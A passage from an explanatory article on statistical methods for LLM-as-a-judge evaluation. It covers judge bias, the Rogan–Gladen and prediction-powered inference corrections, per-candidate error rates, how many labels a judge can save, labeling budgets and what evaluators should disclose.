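Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The judges were measured against voters' preferences, so the two smaller judges that ranked highest were closer to the voters' taste but not necessarily correct more often.

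### Why the two kinds of accuracy diverge

Flash-Lite agreed poorly with individual votes but ranked the candidates well. Its disagreements must have mostly cancelled out, and a single person's vote is a noisy standard. For 22 of the 23 candidate pairs with a clear gap in the human votes, 25 Flash-Lite verdicts were enough to reliably identify the voters' favorite. For eight of those pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same.

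More verdicts don't help when a judge's errors favor particular candidates. On 16 of the 23 pairs, GPT-6 Luna failed to find the voters' favorite reliably at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Gera and colleagues saw similar favoritism in JuStRank. Many judges ranked the model Athene-70B first, far too high, and their median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, although people had placed it 27th.

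A judge can be right about most answers and still reverse the ranking of two candidates. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and accept any answer that matches its own. Candidate A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and candidate B is right on the same 80 and 10 more. The judge accepts 95 of A's answers and only 90 of B's, because A shares more of the judge's wrong answers.

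| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 90 |
| Correct answers accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Observed score | 95 | 90 |

The judge gives the right verdict on 80% of each candidate's answers but ranks the weaker candidate first. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that the ranking is always reversed on yes-or-no questions if every candidate knows everything the judge knows and more. They also show that if all we know is that a judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of each candidate's answers, its ranking is certain to be right only for candidates whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). At 90% agreement, the scores must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

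### Correcting the pass rate

The true pass rate comes from rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's acceptance rate. If the judge accepts a share *S* of correct answers and rejects a share *R* of wrong ones, that formula becomes

observed = 1 − *R* + *p*(*S* + *R* − 1),

where *p* is the true share of correct answers. Therefore

*p* = (observed + *R* − 1)/(*S* + *R* − 1).

For an observed rate of 0.70, with *S* = 0.96 and *R* = 0.75, the corrected rate is 0.45/0.71, or about 0.63. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 634 would be correct. The judge would accept about 608 of those and about 92 of the 366 wrong ones, for a total of 700, matching the observed rate of 0.70.

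The formula is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

Lee and colleagues, who recommend this correction in their paper on reporting judges' scores, show that the judge's two kinds of error balance when *p* = (1 − *R*)/(2 − *S* − *R*), which is 0.86 in this example. The observed score is too high when *p* is below that value and too low when it is above.

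The corrected score also needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in *S* and *R*. With *o* for the observed rate, *n* judged answers, and a separate labeled set of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong answers, the variance is approximately

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₁] / (*S* + *R* − 1)².

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labeled answers of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.70. Having the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would narrow it only to 0.58 to 0.69, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

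### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the judge's total error directly, without separating it into two rates. The evaluator labels a random sample of the candidate's own answers, has the judge grade them as well, and calculates

estimate = pass rate on unlabeled answers + average of (label − verdict) on labeled answers,

where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong.

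Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 unlabeled answers, and people label 200 more.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 125 | 5 | 130 |
| Wrong answers | 17 | 53 | 70 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The judge passes 71% of the labeled answers, but only 65% are correct. Its score is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

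The variance is the variance of the verdicts divided by the number of unlabeled answers, plus the variance of (label − verdict) divided by the number of labeled ones. If the judge is poor, that second part can make the estimate worse than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this with a weight *λ*:

estimate = accuracy on labeled answers + *λ*(pass rate on unlabeled answers − pass rate on labeled answers).

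Setting *λ* = 1 gives the previous formula, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. In this example, the variance is smallest when *λ* is about 0.66.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Labels alone | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
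| PPI++ | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.69 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval contains none of the corrected estimates. The error-rate correction does slightly worse than the labels alone because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the fact that 65% of the labeled answers were correct.

A more intuitive calculation gives nearly the same result as PPI++. In the labeled sample, 88% of the answers the judge accepted and 8.6% of those it rejected were correct. Applying those rates to the unlabeled answers, of which the judge accepted 70%, gives 0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.086, or 0.64. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation, called the *efficient influence function estimator*.

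The error-rate correction is more useful when the labels come from somewhere else, such as an earlier candidate's answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require that assumption, but it does require labeled answers that are representative of the ones being scored.

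### Why one correction for all candidates can fail

A judge's error rates often differ between candidates. Suppose candidate X is right 60% of the time and candidate Y 65%. The judge accepts 96% of correct answers from both, but it rejects 60% of X's wrong answers and 85% of Y's. X's wrong answers may be more persuasive, or X may make the same mistakes as the judge.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.65 |
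| Observed score | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Corrected with each candidate's own rates | 0.60 | 0.65 |

X has the higher observed score. The judge's rejection rate on the two candidates' pooled wrong answers is about 72%, and correcting both scores with that rate widens the false gap from 6 points to 9. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same number, so it cannot change the order.

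In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (Youden's *J* of 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
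|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave a wrong result with high confidence, and the separate correction's result was too uncertain to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled sample, so an unrepresentative sample can skew its estimate.

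Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each candidate and checking whether the difference between candidates could be zero. This check would have revealed the biology problem but not a milder one in mathematics. There, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B.

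### How many labels can a judge save?

In a paper presented at ICLR 2025, Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the candidate, its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed for an equally precise score, however many answers it grades.

The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between verdicts and labels. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ makes *n* labels as informative as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) labels alone. If the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate is right, then *ρ*² can't exceed one half. Such a judge misgrades at least as many answers as the candidate got wrong, so its errors obscure the accuracy it is supposed to measure.

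If a candidate is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 93% of its correct answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, the judge agrees with the labels 89.7% of the time. Although agreement is high, *ρ*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, is only 0.23. Combining the judge's scores with 100 labels then gives an estimate about as precise as 130 labels would give alone.

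The proof assumes that

- labels and verdicts are both yes or no
- the labeled answers are a random sample
- the estimate is unbiased
- the method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.

For PPI++, the researchers extended the result to judges that report probabilities. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

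The limit doesn't apply when judging is clearly easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could in principle make each label worth four labels used without a judge. In the 200-answer example, the judge made 22 mistakes and the candidate made 70. With unlimited verdicts, each label would be worth about 2.3. A checked reference answer can also make judging easier, but someone has to supply one for every question.

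The theorem doesn't cover the method in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Zhang, 2026), which uses the questions themselves and a signal other than a judge's verdicts. Auxiliary models write two other responses to each question, and the candidate under test chooses between them. These choices help predict whether the candidate will answer the question correctly. The method then adjusts the measured accuracy for chance variation in the choices, which the evaluator can sample repeatedly without more labels.

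Zhang tested the method on ten models with 50 labeled GPQA Diamond questions. The average error in estimated accuracy fell from 5.2 points with labels alone to 2.3 with the method, and all ten estimates improved. If that is typical, the method reduces error more than doubling the number of labels would. Fifty questions are too few to be sure, particularly if all ten models answered the same ones.

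### Spending a labeling budget

The safest way to use the labels is on a random sample of each candidate's answers, because this supports every method in the table above. A pilot of perhaps 30 to 50 answers per candidate gives a rough *J*. If *J* is close to zero for any candidate, the judge adds little, and the evaluator should get a better judge or rely on the labels instead.

The pilot also shows that X needs more labels than Y, because the judge is worse at grading X. With unlimited verdicts and PPI++, an interval of 5 points either side of the estimated difference between them requires about 650 labels, 385 for X and 270 for Y. Without the judge, the same precision requires about 1,440. At this precision, the evaluator would still detect the true five-point gap only about half the time. Using the same questions for both candidates should help, since they will often succeed and fail on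 the same ones.

For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about 10 correct and 10 wrong answers, then choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers that gives the narrowest interval. With *S* = 0.96, *R* = 0.75 and a candidate that is right 20% of the time, the best split of 200 labels is about 180 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. An even split makes the interval 28% wider if test-set error is negligible. A random sample, with about 160 wrong answers, makes it only 3% wider. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict distorts both error rates unless the evaluator reweights the answers afterwards.

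Some labels can be used to decide which verdicts to accept. Li and colleagues used labels to set a confidence threshold for Jev, the cheap judging model. They accepted Jev's verdicts above the threshold and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold with the best measured accuracy had a 45% risk of making accuracy more than two points worse than using GPT-6 Astra alone. A more cautious rule, based on the lower end of the confidence interval, cut that risk to about 5%.

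The labels also need checking. On 240 answers from HaluEval, Jev had 30 apparent errors and GPT-6 had 32. A person who could see neither the original labels nor the judges' verdicts then reviewed the disputed items, along with some controls. With the corrected labels, Jev had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4, which reversed their ranking.

### What to disclose

Readers need enough detail to work out what the judge could have copied and how much its errors could have changed the result. The table combines Fiedler's checklist, an audit trail that Yang and colleagues proposed, and a record of who saw the labels.

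| Disclose | Details |
|---|---|
| Who saw which labels | Whether the judge, the human graders or the person who wrote the prompt saw them, and whether the candidates could have met them in training |
| The prompts | The full text, including references, examples and the order of the answers, with the judge's exact version and settings |
| Unusable verdicts | How many replies the program could not read, and how it counted those and ties |
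| Error rates for each candidate | *S*, *R* and *J* with intervals, and the number of correct and wrong answers behind them |
| The scores | Observed and corrected scores, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers |

The prompt writer belongs in the first row because a prompt tuned on the labeled answers will seem more accurate on those answers than on new ones. Han and Kim used 1,000 comparisons to check their setup, then fixed the prompt and analysis code before collecting verdicts on the other 4,000. They also disclosed that they had dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

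The way unusable verdicts are counted can greatly affect measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points from the first round to the final verdict. But their program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.
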